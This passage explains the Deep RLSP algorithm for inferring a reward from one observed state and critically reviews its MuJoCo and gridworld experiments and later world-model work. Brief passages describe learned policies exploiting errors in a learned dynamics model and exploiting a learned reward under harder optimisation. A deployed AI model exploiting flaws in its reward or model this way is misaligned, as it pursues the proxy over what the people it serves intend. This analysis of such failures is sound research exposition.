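The first factor is the *inverse policy*, which gives the probability of each action Alice might have taken just before reaching a state. The second is the *inverse environment dynamics*, which give the probability of each state she might have taken that action from. The robot starts at $s_0$, draws an action and then a previous state, and repeats this $T$ times.

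The inverse dynamics model in Deep RLSP infers an unknown state, whereas most researchers use "inverse dynamics" for a model that infers the action between two known states, as the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) does.

Suppose Alice is in a hallway with the kitchen to the west and the bedroom to the east, and that she was equally likely to have been in either room a moment ago. Under the current reward, she steps into the hallway 80% of the time from the kitchen and 20% of the time from the bedroom. By Bayes' rule, the inverse policy gives a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$ that she walked east. If she walked east, she must have been in the kitchen, so the inverse environment dynamics give only one possible previous state.

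If the robot then changes the reward so that Alice leaves the kitchen only 40% of the time, the probability that she walked east falls to 0.67. The robot therefore has to relearn the inverse policy whenever it changes the reward.

In principle, the inverse environment dynamics depend on the reward too. If there were two rooms to the west, Alice's habits would affect which of them she probably came from. Deep RLSP learns this model only once, which is exact only if an action and the state it led to determine the previous state. Lindner and colleagues suspect that their simulators are close to this case, describing the dynamics as "almost deterministic" in both directions.

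### Comparing the two simulations

The robot adds up the features along each simulated path and takes the difference of the averages:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s'_t)\Big]$$

Each forward simulation starts from the state $s_{-T}$ that a backward simulation reached. Deep RLSP raises the reward weight of features that are more common in the backward simulations than in the forward ones, and lowers the weight of those that are less common.

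It might seem that the two should always agree, since one set of models is the inverse of the other. They differ because the observed state constrains only the backward simulations. In the earlier example of a vase that stays broken, if the robot finds the vase whole after three steps, it is whole throughout every backward simulation but can break in the forward ones:

| Current weight on broken vases | Broken states, backward | Broken states, forward | Gradient |
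|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 2.77 | −2.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.13 | −2.13 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

If the robot had taken its observed state from one of its own forward simulations, the difference would average to zero over many tries. A large difference means that Alice, if she had the current weights, would rarely have left the room like this.

Deep RLSP estimates each average from 200 simulated paths. For the vase at a weight of 0, the forward average would typically differ from the true value of 2.125 by about 0.07, which is too small to make the direction of the update uncertain. If the robot observes several independent states, it averages their gradients.

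### What dropping the correction costs

Lindner and colleagues leave out the exact gradient's correction for luck. Estimating it would require new forward simulations from every step of every backward path. With 200 paths of ten steps, the robot would have to simulate forward from 2,000 points, compared with only 200 starting states under the shortened formula.

As the sturdy vase example showed, the omission matters when chance plays a part. Deep RLSP is more prone to this error than the exact algorithm would be, because its published update has no prior to keep the weights small.

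In an earlier example, the robot found dust on a table where dust settles half the time, and without the correction the gradient was +0.5. Alice can't affect the dust, so raising the weight on dust doesn't change the forward simulations. The gradient stays at +0.5, so the weight rises for as long as the algorithm runs.

### The algorithm in order

Deep RLSP begins by collecting a dataset of actions and their effects in the environment. Lindner and colleagues used a random policy, though they say that human play or curiosity-driven exploration would also work. In the inverted pendulum environment, where the controller has to keep a pole upright, random actions make the pole fall almost at once, so models trained on this data never learned what a balanced pole looks like. Lindner and colleagues therefore added recordings of an expert balancing the pole, which means that part of the data came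 from a controller that already did what the algorithm was supposed to infer.

**Features.** The algorithm next trains a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn together without labels. The encoder turns a state into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the state from them. Lindner and colleagues trained the networks on 100 random runs and used the encoder's 30 numbers as the features. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but no one has to write them by hand. Learning the features from the observed state itself would fail, because a reward for that exact state would explain it perfectly.

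A standard variational autoencoder also includes a penalty that pulls its features towards a bell-shaped distribution. Lindner and colleagues reduced that penalty to a thousandth of its normal weight, which made the rebuilt states much more accurate. They suspect the full penalty was too strong because the 30 features outnumber the measurements in the original state, so they weren't compressing anything.

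These features reflect whatever varies in the dataset, which may not include what Alice cares about. In the 2019 gridworlds, a door is one square among many, so Lindner and colleagues did not expect an autoencoder to pick it out and kept the handwritten features there.

**Inverse environment dynamics.** A second network learns to predict the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. It trains on 1,000 random runs and uses the raw measurements, not the 30 features. Predicting the change in state worked better than predicting the previous state directly. To make the model more robust, Lindner and colleagues added a little noise to its training data and limited its predictions to the range of values seen in training.

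The algorithm then sets the past horizon $T$ to 1 and repeats the following steps.

The algorithm needs a **policy** that describes how Alice would act under the current reward. Exact RLSP computes it with soft value iteration. Deep RLSP uses *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network to maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. A Boltzmann-rational Alice has the same objective. For the half-cheetah, each update takes 10,000 simulated steps and usually starts from the previous policy.

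Soft actor-critic learns one policy for all times, whereas exact RLSP computes a separate policy for each step until the robot arrives. The simulated Alice therefore doesn't become less careful as the robot's arrival approaches, the way she does in exact RLSP.

The **inverse policy** is another network, which learns to guess an action from the state that followed it. To get training examples, the algorithm lets the current policy act from stored states and records the actions and the states that followed. Several actions may have led to the same state, so Lindner and colleagues used a *mixture density network*, which outputs a blend of five bell curves instead of a single answer. If Alice might have pushed hard left or hard right, a network with one answer could output the average, no push at all, which she would never have chosen.

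The algorithm runs the 200 backward and 200 forward simulations, multiplies the difference in their features by a learning rate of 0.01, and adds the result to the reward weights.

The horizon $T$ increases by 1 when the gradient becomes small enough or after ten updates, and the algorithm continues until $T$ reaches 10. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual lengthening crucial. Short backward and forward simulations are easier to bring into agreement, and the learned models have fewer steps in which to make errors.

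These settings allow at most about 100 reward updates, or around a million simulated steps of policy training for the half-cheetah. Because there is no prior, this limit also keeps the weights from growing indefinitely.

### What Deep RLSP learns and what it is given

The 2019 paper expressed the hope that later work would no longer need known dynamics or handwritten features. Deep RLSP goes some way towards both:

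| Part of the calculation | Exact RLSP | Deep RLSP |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Handwritten | Learned once from the dataset |
| Forward dynamics | Table of probabilities | Simulator supplied by the designers |
| Alice's policy | Exact, for each time step | Learned, retrained after each reward update |
| Pasts that fit the observed state | All of them, added up | 200 samples from two learned inverse models |
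| Correction for luck | Included | Left out |
| Starting state | Known, or given a prior | Not used |

Deep RLSP uses a simulator to train the policy, run the forward simulations and produce training examples for the inverse policy. In a blog post, Lindner and colleagues explain that they did not need to learn the forward dynamics because they had a simulator. A simulator is a weaker requirement than a table of probabilities for every state, but the designers of a household robot would still need something that predicts what happens to vases, dust and people.

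### Giving up the starting state

The gradient formula has no term for the robot's belief about where Alice started. In an exact calculation, the inverse models would include that information. In Lindner and colleagues' example, the robot sees Alice leave San Francisco airport, and the inverse policy should propose a different flight depending on whether she started in New York or Tokyo.

To make use of this, the robot would have to train the inverse models only on paths of length $T$ that begin where Alice might have begun. Deep RLSP trains them on a variety of paths instead, so the training data act as the prior. In the hallway example, we assumed Alice was equally likely to have been in the kitchen or the bedroom, and the probability that she came from the kitchen was 0.8. If the training data contain four times as many visits to the bedroom as to the kitchen, the same calculation gives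 0.5. The robot's belief about Alice's past therefore depends partly on which states its simulations happened to visit.

Lindner and colleagues accept this loss because it lets them train the inverse models on the kinds of state where the algorithm will use them, and apply the algorithm in environments where the starting state is unknown. They also argue that $T$ no longer matters much because it doesn't have to match the time since a known starting point, so they can increase it gradually.

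Deep RLSP can get stuck on a solution in which nothing ever happened. If the inverse models propose that Alice has been standing in $s_0$ all along, and the current policy is to stand still, the backward and forward simulations are identical. The gradient is then zero, so the algorithm changes nothing. In the apple example, this would mean that the two apples had always been in the basket. The robot can rule this out if it knows that the basket started empty.

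Lindner and colleagues did not run into this problem in their experiments. One possible reason is that a half-cheetah in mid-stride can't have been in the same state a moment earlier, since its state includes its speed. A person in a tidy room could easily have been standing still, so the problem seems more likely there.

They also tested a remedy that gives a backward path more weight if its first state resembles one where Alice might plausibly have begun. They measured the resemblance by the angle between the two states' lists of measurements. The remedy made no difference in the gridworlds and little overall in the simulated robots. But the do-nothing solution had not appeared in those tests even without the remedy, so the tests can't show whether the remedy would prevent it.

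### Why the past stops at ten steps

In the blog post, Lindner and Shah write that alternating between the two inverse models can simulate the past "arbitrarily far", but in practice horizons of up to 30 steps gave worse results than 10. When Lindner and colleagues looked at the simulated pasts, the first 10 steps back seemed reasonable, but errors became much larger between 10 and 30. They think the inverse environment dynamics are responsible, because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small mistake carries into every earlier state.

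In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) describe a similar problem in forward prediction, for models that learn physical systems from video. If a model shrinks the differences between states by 1% per step, the differences keep about 92% of their size over eight prediction steps in training, so the fault is hard to notice. After 50 steps, they keep only about 60%.

Errors can grow even faster when simulating backwards. As an invented example, suppose friction removes a tenth of any difference in joint speed at every step. Two robots whose speeds differ by 1 will differ by only 0.35 after ten steps. In reverse, an error of 1 in the speed grows to 2.9 after ten steps back and about 24 after thirty. Even a perfect inverse model would amplify an error in its input this way, because friction removes information about the past. Lindner and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but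 it would fit what they observed.

Deep RLSP uses the simulator to keep these errors out of its training data. Before storing a step from a backward path, the algorithm sets the simulator to the predicted earlier state, carries out the predicted action and records the resulting state. The stored step is physically correct, even if Alice could never have got from that earlier state to $s_0$. The feature counts still come from the uncorrected path, so the errors affect the reward.

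Lindner and colleagues also tried replacing the inverse environment dynamics model with a mixture density network, which can represent several possible previous states. It did no better, probably because their simulators rarely allow more than one previous state. The network might help more in a house, where a broken vase on the floor could have fallen from a table or a shelf.

Retraining this model and the features while the algorithm ran didn't help either, and sometimes made the results significantly worse. Lindner and colleagues think this happened because the features changed too much, so the other networks had to keep relearning and forgot what they had learned before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

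### Trying to do without the simulator

Two of the failed variants matter most for real homes, because both tried to learn the forward dynamics.

Lindner and colleagues tried a *recurrent state-space model*, a network that learns a compact description of the state and a rule for how it changes. The model stores information from earlier observations, so it could in principle handle a robot that sees only part of a room. The existing models were too brittle to learn good dynamics reliably, and the inferred reward and policy worked inside the model but not in the actual environment.

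In the other, they trained an ordinary forward model on the initial dataset, much as they had trained the inverse model. This failed in the same way, probably because the policy learns to do whatever earns reward in the model, including exploiting its mistakes, and a model trained on random behaviour makes many mistakes in the situations that skilled behaviour reaches.

Deep RLSP can infer rewards for robots with continuous movements when a reliable simulator is available, but the version that would suit an unfamiliar house did not work. Lindner and colleagues say that even the inverse models they used were hard to train well enough, and that their simple training methods are unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots. They were optimistic that their algorithm would benefit from progress in learned models of the world.

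### Newer world models

Researchers have since made progress on the forward half of the problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes training robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a learned video model, a setup similar to the one that failed for Lindner and colleagues. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) addresses compounding errors by training a predictor on states it generated itself, so that its training data includes its own mistakes. A second network checks that these states still show which action was taken. In *Rollback* (2026), recordings from a real robot keep correcting the model while the policy improves inside it.

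*Rollback* also rewinds its world model, but only to earlier moments it has stored. It can return to a decision and try another action, whereas a robot arriving in Alice's room has no stored moments to return to.

Few of the newer models predict the past, and those that do so have other purposes for it. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a backward model alongside a forward one because this improves the description of the state, but it plans with only the forward model.

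*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "reverse world model", the closest counterpart to the inverse model in Deep RLSP. Singh and colleagues reversed the order of an agent's stored experience, paired each image with the action that led to it, and trained a network to predict what came before. The network uses compact learned descriptions of images, a kind of state that Lindner and colleagues could not get to work.

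The model was meant to explain an agent's behaviour to its users. If the agent didn't do what someone expected, the model could draw a picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to do it. Singh and colleagues tested whether these pictures helped people find out why an agent in a simple game had failed to make coffee. They didn't test whether the model stays accurate over a long simulated past. They also deliberately overfitted the agent to fixed game worlds, so the model may not work in new ones.

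In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky and colleagues run time backwards using a forward model whose every step can be undone exactly, so they don't need to train a separate inverse model. The model learns a function that plays the role of energy in physics and derives the motion from it. This guarantees that two different states never merge into one, so reversing the time step and replaying the actions in reverse order leads back to the starting state.

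Whether this recovers the true past depends on how well the model has learned the physics. On videos of simulated pendulums, the backward predictions were about as accurate as the forward ones and stayed much better than chance for up to 20 steps. That is twice the horizon that worked in Deep RLSP, but the figures aren't comparable because pendulums are much simpler than the half-cheetah.

The method would not transfer directly to Alice's room. It needs a recording of the actions, which the robot doesn't have, so the robot would still need an inverse policy to guess them. The method also can't follow systems that lose a lot of energy to friction, and Yalovetzky and colleagues leave contact between objects to future work. Contact matters here because walking robots depend on contact with the ground and a vase breaks when it hits the floor.

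These models could replace individual parts of Deep RLSP, but nobody appears to have published a test of any of them for inferring a reward from a single state. It is also untested whether a newer backward model would stay accurate beyond ten steps on a robot like the half-cheetah.

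## What did the continuous-control experiments show?

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to compare reinforcement learning methods. They used three simulated bodies: the inverted pendulum, the half-cheetah, and the hopper, a single jointed leg that has to hop forward without falling. They did not give Deep RLSP the standard reward for each task. Instead, they used that reward to train a controller for Deep RLSP to imitate, and later to score the imitation.

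In their blog post, Lindner and colleagues compare this with learning from human feedback, where a person had to judge 750 pairs of video clips before the half-cheetah learned to run forward. Deep RLSP uses one or a few states and no human feedback.

### Where the observed states came from

For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Deep RLSP also uses to model Alice. They sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from runs of this *source policy* and gave them to Deep RLSP. They also included a version of the half-cheetah task that requires running backward. They ran each experiment three times, changing only the random seed.

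No person acted in any of these tests. The source policy also fits the model of Alice unusually well, since it learned by the same method and used the same body and simulator as the learner. A method that failed under these conditions would be very unlikely to work with people, but success is much weaker evidence about how the method would cope with someone who forgets things, changes her mind or shares her house.

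Unlike a snapshot of a room, a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as positions, so a single observed state shows how fast the half-cheetah is moving and in which direction. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task a little easier than it sounds. The equivalent in Alice's house would be a robot that arrives while she is still walking and can measure her speed.

The observed states came from anywhere in a run, although the model treats each one as the final state. Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that it is reasonable to treat the state either as the end of a trajectory or as a random draw from an infinitely long one. The second reading fits a running cheetah better, because its task never ends.

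### The comparison methods

*AverageFeatures* ignores the past altogether. It sets the reward weights to the average features of the $N$ observed states, up to scaling:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(s_0^{(i)}\big)$$

The baseline method gives the agent more reward in states whose features point in the same direction as the observed ones. If Deep RLSP can't beat this baseline, simulating the past has added nothing.

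*Waypoints* is a variant for several observed states. It rewards the agent for resembling whichever observed state is currently closest, rather than their average. The choice could in principle matter, because the average of ten postures from a running stride may not be a posture that any runner adopts. With one observed state, the two methods are identical.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. It learns from transitions, each made up of a state, the action taken there and the next state. GAIL received one transition for every state that Deep RLSP received, so it also had the actions. But it had only between 1 and 50 transitions, far less data than such methods normally get. Imitation is already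 hard with one full demonstration, which contains a long sequence of states and actions, and *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) lists the limitations of earlier methods in that setting.

### Running from one state

These are the average true rewards when each method had one state (or one transition) to learn from, with standard errors in brackets:

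| Task | Source policy | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Half-cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Half-cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, falls penalised | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

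The half-cheetah's score is roughly its speed summed over 1,000 steps, minus a small penalty for effort. Given a single state, Deep RLSP learned to run, while GAIL did not. But when running backward, Deep RLSP reached about 43% of the source policy's score, while AverageFeatures reached 93%. AverageFeatures also scored higher running forward, but with three seeds and errors this large, that difference is inconclusive.

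Lindner and colleagues were surprised by how well AverageFeatures did. They conclude that a single state specifies running very well, even for a method that uses no information about the dynamics beyond what the learned features contain. This is probably because the observed state includes velocities. Suppose, to simplify, that one feature is speed and that the observed half-cheetah is moving at 10. AverageFeatures then gives speed a weight of 10, so the agent's reward per step is 100 at a speed of 10 and 130 at a speed of 13. The agent will therefore run as fast as it can, which is also what the true reward encourages.

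If Deep RLSP's forward simulations run faster than its backward ones, the gradient lowers the weight on speed, so at best it learns to run like the source policy. The score counts speed, not resemblance to that policy, so these tasks don't penalize a method for running faster than the source policy.

With ten states, the results were as follows:

| Task | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints |
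|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, forward | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −10 (23) |
| Half-cheetah, backward | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −80 (388) |
| Hopper, falls penalised | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 709 (133) |

Deep RLSP's results were much more consistent with more than one state. Its standard error for running backward fell from 2,733 to 249. The one-state figures would fit two runs that scored about 8,500 and one that scored about 260, so the usual problem with a single state seems to be occasional outright failure rather than a consistently slower gait. Fifty states brought no further gain.

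Agents trained with Waypoints hardly moved in either direction, possibly because they could satisfy its reward by staying close to one of the ten postures without going through the others.

### The pendulum

The pendulum is the only standard task in which Deep RLSP scored clearly higher on average than AverageFeatures. A run earns one point for each step the pole stays up, and scores range from 0 to 1,000. Deep RLSP's average of 303 and standard error of 299 over three runs are possible only if one run scored about 900 and the other two scored almost nothing. If the two poor runs had equal scores, each scored $303 - 299 = 4$ and the good run scored $303 + 2 \times 299 = 901$.

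Deep RLSP's average score of 303 is misleading because no run scored close to that. One controller balanced the pole nearly to the end, and two dropped it immediately.

The averages with 10 and 50 states were 335 and 339, which both again fit one success in three. Lindner and colleagues also reran the pendulum experiment with their remedy for pasts in which nothing happens. The averages were then 6 with 1 state (no successes), 667 with 10 states (two successes) and 5 with 50 states (no successes).

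That makes about five successes in eighteen runs. If each run had a 30% chance of success whatever the settings, a group of three would have no successes 34% of the time, one success 44% of the time and two 19% of the time. Luck alone could therefore explain the whole pattern, so it gives no evidence that more observed states or the remedy made a difference.

The expert recordings in the pendulum's training data also contributed to those successes, and a household robot would rarely have a recording of someone doing the job it is trying to infer. But the expert data were not enough by themselves, since AverageFeatures, which relies on learned features in the same way, scored 6.

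GAIL balanced the pole perfectly from one transition, but it failed to make the half-cheetah run and scored below zero. A likely explanation is that the pole-balancing run ends when the pole falls. If the discriminator's reward is always positive, the agent gets more reward by making the run last longer, which in this task means keeping the pole balanced, so almost any positive reward would work. The half-cheetah's runs don't end early, so GAIL had no such help there.

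### Two ways to score the hopper

In the usual version of the hopper task, a run ends when the hopper falls. In this version, Deep RLSP scored 68 from one state, GAIL scored 991, and the source policy scored 3,274.

The videos gave a different impression. Deep RLSP's hoppers did hop, but they often fell, which ended the run and stopped them from earning more points. GAIL's policies stood still or toppled slowly. The hopper earns a point for each step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points. A policy that never hops can therefore outscore one that hops well for a second and then falls.

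Lindner and colleagues therefore scored the same policies again in a version of the task where a fall reduces the reward but doesn't end the run. Deep RLSP's score rose from 68 to 1,850 with one observed state and reached 2,998 with ten, close to the source policy's 3,363. GAIL's score stayed at about 990.

Choosing a new measure after seeing the results invites suspicion, particularly when it favours one's own method. Here the authors had a reason that anyone can check in the videos, and they reported both sets of scores. The new measure also favoured AverageFeatures, which scored 2,537 with one state and 3,103 with ten. The rescoring is therefore evidence that Deep RLSP had learned something about hopping, but not that simulating the past had helped.

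All the methods that inferred a reward failed under the stricter measure, which a designer would still want if the hopper had to stay on its feet.

### Balancing and jumping

Running and hopping already have hand-written rewards, so there is no need to infer them. Lindner and colleagues wanted to test behaviours that would be hard to specify by hand. They ran DADS, an algorithm that discovers distinct ways of moving without any reward, and chose two of the skills it found for the half-cheetah, balancing on the front leg and jumping. They again sampled one or a few states from each skill.

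Lindner and colleagues introduce the balancing half-cheetah with the example of a house of cards. Someone who walks into a room and sees one will immediately move more carefully, even if they have never been in that situation before. The argument from effort applies here too, since a house of cards can't build itself. Similarly, very few ways of moving leave a half-cheetah upright on its front leg, so that posture is strong evidence about what the controller was doing. An ordinary crouch would reveal little, because many ways of moving could lead to it.

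There is no true reward for balancing, so Lindner and colleagues watched videos of the learned policies and judged them by eye. Among the methods that infer a reward, only Deep RLSP came close to the original skills. GAIL's results were mixed. With the policy that Deep RLSP learned from a single balancing state, the agent's head sometimes touched the ground. Lindner and colleagues said that this policy didn't seem particularly good at balancing, and claimed only that it had learned the broad outline of the skill.

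They also tried to measure the resemblance by training a discriminator to tell each learned policy from the original skill, but the results were inconclusive. A discriminator can be a poor measure of resemblance because it may rely on a small, consistent difference in a joint angle and score a good imitation no higher than a bad one.

These two skills are nevertheless the best evidence that Deep RLSP's backward simulations help with continuous movement. AverageFeatures may have fallen short because its reward has no upper limit. Suppose that one feature measures how far the body tilts forward, and the balancing half-cheetah has a tilt of 1. AverageFeatures rewards a tilt of 2 twice as much, so the agent may tip over, whereas overshooting in the running task made it faster. With Deep RLSP, the forward simulations would tilt further than the backward ones, and the algorithm would lower the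 feature's weight in response.

This evidence is limited because it covers only two skills in one body, and the people who designed the method judged the results. They published the videos and code, so readers can form their own view. A stronger test would have asked outside viewers to match each learned policy to the original skill without knowing which method produced it.

### Optimising the reward harder

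Lindner and colleagues found that behaviour got worse when they optimised the learned reward more thoroughly. If the reward were accurate, optimising it more thoroughly should have improved behaviour.

Learned rewards often have this problem. Deep RLSP fits its weights by comparing simulated paths of at most ten steps under policies that it has trained only briefly, so the weights are right at most for the movements that appear in those simulations. A policy that trains for longer can reach states that none of the simulations visited, where the features may take extreme values and the reward may be high for no good reason. The brief training that made Deep RLSP practical to run probably also kept its policies near the states where the reward made sense.

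The finding matters more because a robot can't always use the policy that Deep RLSP learns along the way. It could in the experiments because the observed agent and the learner had the same body, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this would not hold in a realistic application. Alice has two hands and can climb stairs, whereas her robot may have one arm and wheels, so it can't copy her policy. It would have to plan with the inferred reward, which became less reliable under optimisation.

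The experiments also gave the robot no separate task. The gridworld robot combined Alice's care for the vase with an order to reach the purple door, but no experiment combined the reward inferred from a balancing half-cheetah with an instruction to go somewhere. Lindner and colleagues say that they concentrated on imitation and that learning constraints, such as not breaking vases, remains a promising use of Deep RLSP. They tested that use only in the gridworlds.

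### The gridworlds again

Lindner and colleagues ran Deep RLSP on the 2019 gridworlds with the original handwritten features. This tested whether sampling pasts can replace summing over them exactly, but not whether a robot can learn suitable features. Deep RLSP behaved broadly as exact RLSP had, and it avoided breaking the vase on the way to the purple door.

AverageFeatures broke that vase because it copies the observed features into its weights. The relevant feature is the number of broken vases, which is 0 in the observed state, so the weight on broken vases is also 0 and the robot has no reason to take the detour.

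If the designers had counted intact vases instead, the observed value would have been 1. In the ten-step room from earlier, ignoring all other features, the detour would then earn 4 points for the door and 10 for the intact vase. The direct path would earn 6 for the door and 2 for the vase, which breaks at step 3. The robot would take the detour because it earns 14 points and the direct path earns 8.

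Exact RLSP doesn't have this weakness. The numbers of broken and whole vases add up to a constant, so Alice's simulated behaviour is the same whichever one the designers count. After one step, the estimate is either −0.40 for broken vases or +0.40 for whole ones, and the robot acts the same way in both cases.

AverageFeatures fails on the vase partly because of the choice of feature, and a different choice would have hidden the failure. The underlying problem would remain, because AverageFeatures rewards whatever the observed state has a lot of. It would reward dust on the shelves in proportion to how much had settled there, and it would reward the battery Alice left unused, even though she was using her batteries up. It would also treat a vase she walked around every day and a vase in a corner she never visited as equally good evidence of what she wants. A method has to consider the past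 to distinguish these cases.

The half-cheetah's state includes nothing like dust, only the body's own posture and movement, which the controller largely determines. This rules out most of the cases in which simulating the past could help, and partly explains why AverageFeatures did so well at running and hopping. The vase tests do require simulating the past, but they are very small. The balancing and jumping tests appear to require it too, but nobody has measured how much they depend on it.

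### Work since 2021

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Deep RLSP experiments or a direct extension of the algorithm. The authors released their code, HumanCompatibleAI's *deep-rlsp* (2021), so a rerun with more seeds would be fairly easy to start. As of May 2025, the repository showed no changes since 4 May 2021 and had six forks (copies other people made to work on). Someone may have used a fork to run tests without publishing them.

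Some later work on a related problem, learning from very little expert data, compares states instead of simulating the past. *Case-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Temporal Coherence* (2022) gives an agent a tenth of an expert's trajectory, without the actions. A neural network learns to predict whether one state can be reached from another within a set number of steps, and the agent treats such pairs as similar. When the agent's state is similar to one of the expert's, its reward is the expert state's position in the trajectory, so later states give higher rewards. Otherwise, it receives a penalty.

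This is a more careful measure of similarity than the one in AverageFeatures. A whole vase and a broken one may be alike in most measurements, but no sequence of steps turns the broken one back into the whole one. The order of the expert's states also shows the direction of progress. A single observed state has no order, so the agent could only try to reach that state and stay near it. The tests covered four standard reinforcement learning tasks, so they also provide no evidence about how people leave their rooms.

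*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) comes closer to Alice's situation, although its subject is what counts as a catastrophe. In its example, a human player spends a long time shaping a Minecraft world to suit their own reward before a designer decides whether to introduce an AI agent. The state at that moment is the equivalent of $s_0$. If the designer leaves the agent out, the player keeps improving the world, which is more realistic than RLSP's assumption that Alice stops caring about anything once the robot arrives. The 2021 experiments also lacked an observed state that a person had produced, with plenty in it that the person had never touched. A world like this one, with a real player, would provide that.
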